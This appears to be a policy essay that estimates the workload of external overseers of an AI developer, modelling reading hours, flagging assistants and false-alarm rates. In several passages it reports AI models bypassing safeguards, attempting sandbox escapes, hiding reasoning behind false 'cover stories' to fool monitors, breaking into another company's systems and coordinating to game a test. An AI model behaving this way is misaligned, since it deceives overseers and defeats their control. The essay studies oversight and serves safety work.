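| Risk reports | 4, of 200 pages each | 27 |
| Serious incidents | 12, at 4 hours each | 48 |
| Changes to safety policy | 6, at 4 hours each | 24 |
| Emergencies | 3, at 10 hours each | 30 |
| Regular meetings | 12, at 4 hours each | 48 |
| Keeping up with AI research | | 40 |
| Total | | 325 |

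The total is 25 hours more than each member has, and it includes almost no time to check whether what the company wrote is true.

The figure of 12 incidents also assumes that somebody has already sorted through many more. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, in which models had done things such as bypassing safeguards or trying to avoid monitoring. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some happened in tests designed to provoke misbehavior. If one developer had 10,000 of them, five overseers who did nothing else all year could spend nine minutes on each. In practice, the company's staff would choose the 12 that the overseers discuss.

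Emergencies are the hardest item to schedule. Two days after Anthropic published the Fable 5 card, it issued corrections. The next day, June 12, it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, the date of the Sonnet 5 card, and Anthropic restored access a day later. A committee that meets every three months might not have met between the corrections and the return of access.

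### Hours for each release

If members spend at most a quarter of their time on releases, each has 75 hours a year for them, or 5.8 hours per release. In that time a member could read 173 pages, a little more than half of the Fable 5 card, and would have no time left to discuss it.

Reading only what has changed since earlier cards would help overseers. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.1 card does this because cards now come so often, and it is about 4,500 words long. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards, and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. But outsiders can write such reviews only after the company publishes the card, which is usually too late for overseers deciding whether to allow the release. Somebody would have to prepare the comparison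 for them before that decision.

The next table compares ways to give each release more attention. In every row, a quarter of all hours goes to releases. Half-time members work 900 hours a year, full-time analysts work 1,800, and the short list contains five releases instead of 13.

| Arrangement | Oversight hours a year | Company hours per hour of oversight | Combined hours per release | Each member's hours per release |
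|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members at 300 hours | 1,500 | 6,360 | 29 | 5.8 |
| The same, with the short list | 1,500 | 6,360 | 75 | 15 |
| Five half-time members | 4,500 | 2,120 | 87 | 17.3 |
| Five members and five analysts | 10,500 | 909 | 202 | 5.8 |
| The same, with the short list | 10,500 | 909 | 525 | 15 |

Full-time analysts add the most hours, and five of them would equal less than 0.1% of Anthropic's workforce. With about 200 hours per release, they could trace some of the card's main results back to the original test records. The members' reading time doesn't change, but a ten-page memo from the analysts takes 20 minutes of it, which leaves more than five hours for questions and for the evidence behind the memo. Meta's Oversight Board already uses its staff this way.

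Half-time members would know more themselves, which matters because they have the votes. But few people who run another organization could give the committee 900 hours a year, so it would have to recruit different people. Some of them might come to depend on the income, which could make them less willing to confront the company.

The short list requires nothing extra, but somebody has to decide which releases to leave off it. Anthropic's cards are a starting point. According to them, Sonnet 5 didn't advance the company's most capable technology, and Opus 5 wasn't more capable overall than Fable 5. But in the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions) as higher than for earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. An overseer who skipped every lesser model would miss such a change. Members could instead spend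 an hour on each of the eight minor releases and still have more than 13 hours for each of the other five.

### Adding an assistant

An AI assistant would help more with the company's records than with its system cards. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records that overseers might want to check, such as incident reports and exceptions to safety rules, and 20 of them contain a real problem. Reading them all at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, more than three years of the five members' time.

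If the assistant flags 90 percent of the real problems and 2 percent of the harmless records, it will flag 18 real problems and about 200 harmless records. Checking those 218 flags takes 109 hours, or 7 percent of the members' time budget. If the members spent the same 109 hours reading records at random, they would have a 36 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 problems.

For N records with R real problems, a detection rate of d and a false-alarm rate of f, the number of flags is

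dR + f(N − R).

Real problems are rare, so the second term is usually much larger than the first, and the false-alarm rate determines most of the overseers' workload. How many problems they never hear about depends on the detection rate.

| Share of problems found | False-alarm rate | Flags | Real problems flagged | Hours to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 68 | 18 | 34 |
| 90% | 2% | 218 | 18 | 109 |
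| 90% | 10% | 1,016 | 18 | 508 |
| 64% | 2% | 212 | 13 | 106 |
| 50% | 2% | 210 | 10 | 105 |

The 64 percent is the share of planted errors that the AAAI conference's system found in scientific papers. The other rates are invented, and a committee would have to measure those of its own assistant. If the committee reserved a quarter of its budget for checking flags, it could tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent.

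Half an hour per flag may be too little. If a technical incident takes three hours to understand, 218 flags take 654 hours, which is 44 percent of the five members' time but only 7 percent of the time of five full-time analysts. Tired checkers may also dismiss flags too quickly when only one in 12 is real, as in the main example. If they wrongly dismiss a third of the real problems flagged, they catch 12, slightly fewer than careful checkers would catch with an assistant that finds only 64 percent of real problems.

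The overseers also have to tell the assistant what counts as a problem. According to Mills, Anthropic ran tests in which Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by escaping from a sandbox, a secure testing environment. The model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of the runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 150 attempts, and an assistant that flagged every one would overwhelm the overseers with results that the company had set out to produce. The overseers would probably learn more from attempts in ordinary work, or from a sudden rise in attempts during tests.

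### When the company misses the same problems

The calculation so far leaves out the company's own checks of its records. Suppose that those checks find 18 of the 20 problems and that the assistant detects 90 percent of problems. If the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the company's, it will probably find at least one of the two problems that the company missed, and it has an 81 percent chance of finding both. If the assistant, with the same detection rate, misses the same two, the overseers spend 109 hours and learn only about the 18 problems that the company already knew about.

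In the second case, overseers could still see whether managers had reported and fixed those 18 problems. That would be valuable if managers were withholding information, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a danger the whole company had overlooked.

AI models could cause such shared mistakes by misleading both sets of checks. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to researchers, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. If the company's monitor and the overseers' assistant read the same cover story, it may fool both. An assistant that compared the model's written reasoning with separate evidence, such as which files it changed and which computers it contacted,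 would be less likely to repeat the company's mistake.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged records is a weak safeguard against rare problems, but it works better for common ones. After the assistant has flagged 218 records, 9,782 remain, and two of them contain problems. If overseers read 200 of the remaining records at random, which takes 100 hours, they have a 4 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. If a kind of problem that the assistant can't recognize occurred in 100 of the unflagged records, the chance of finding at least one example would be 87 percent.

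A better test would use problems that got past the company's checks. Analysts could collect incidents that came to light only because an employee complained or an outsider discovered them, remove the later explanations from the files, and count how many of the incidents the assistant finds. The sample would be small, but it would consist of the cases where overseers most need the assistant.

### Work that grows faster than the staff

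Employees' hours now understate the work that overseers have to check, because AI agents do part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor.

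Applying that ratio to Anthropic means also assuming that it has 1,000 researchers and that they use agents as much as OpenAI's do. The agents would then add 5.6 million hours of work to the employees' 9.5 million. The five overseers would have about 10,100 hours of work to oversee for each hour of their own, up from 6,360, even if the company hired no one. An hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, because an agent can do a great deal in an hour or waste it. But even a failed attempt can do damage or break a rule.

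People also take part in less of this work than before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, so agents still fail at most of these longer tasks unless somebody helps. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to release a model.

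This change could weaken alarms as well as add work. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them because agents now solve many of the problems. That saves time, but it also means fewer colleagues look at an experiment, notice something odd and mention it to someone.

More work also produces more records. If the 10,000 records became 30,000 and nothing else changed, the assistant would raise about 650 flags, which would take 326 hours to check. Keeping the workload at 109 hours would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. That may be achievable, because agents are better at monitoring than at some programming tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reported that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs,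 compared with 25 percent at writing the code that delivers models to users. Monitoring a training run mostly means watching for technical faults, but it is closer to an overseer's search than programming is. Agents also log what they do, while much human work leaves no record that an assistant could search.

Anthropic's share filing similarly warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The filing also describes a future in which millions of AI agents work on assignments lasting weeks. Checking the record of one such assignment could take far longer than half an hour.

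Overseers may also learn less from the tests they read about. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure. The work comes from METR, the independent testing organization, and covers public models. If a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, overseers can't learn the difference by reading its results more carefully.

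### Models that stay inside the company

The estimate has organized the overseers' work around releases so far, but a developer may never release its strongest models. In November, Mills cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful models can be released safely. Both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. Their staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, or even whether to train new ones.

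A committee that judged only releases would then spend its hours on the weaker models. The list of five releases could shrink to nothing while the danger grew. Internal models have already caused serious incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in what OpenAI's chief executive called the most severe incident so far. Hundreds of the agents coordinated on a message board to do better on a cybersecurity test. An unreleased model was involved, so a review at the time of release would have come too late.

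Keeping a model internal reduces some risks, because criminals can't use it to plan attacks unless they steal it. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Overseers could instead review other decisions, such as starting to train a more capable model, letting staff use it, giving it access to important systems, and resuming work after a pause. Suppose a developer builds three such models a year and overseers review each one four times. If the members spend the 75 hours they have for releases on these 12 reviews, each review gets 6.25 hours. If they also review 13 releases, each decision gets three hours. Full-time analysts or a shorter list of releases would be even more useful in that case.

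Overseers would also lose outside help. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so Simula and Mowshowitz might have nothing to review. Customers and independent researchers couldn't report strange behavior in a model they had never used. Warnings would have to come mainly from employees or outside testers to whom the company gives access. Anthropic has commissioned an independent safety organization to examine its models' behavior, and overseers could ask to receive that organization's findings directly.

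Restrictions on an internal model are also hard to judge from outside. On August 7, after early evidence of the Astra model's hacking ability, OpenAI moved work on it to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. But the amount given to other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. The other models may well have been safer, so the restriction could still have worked. Overseers who order a similar restriction should ask how the company will use the freed computing power.
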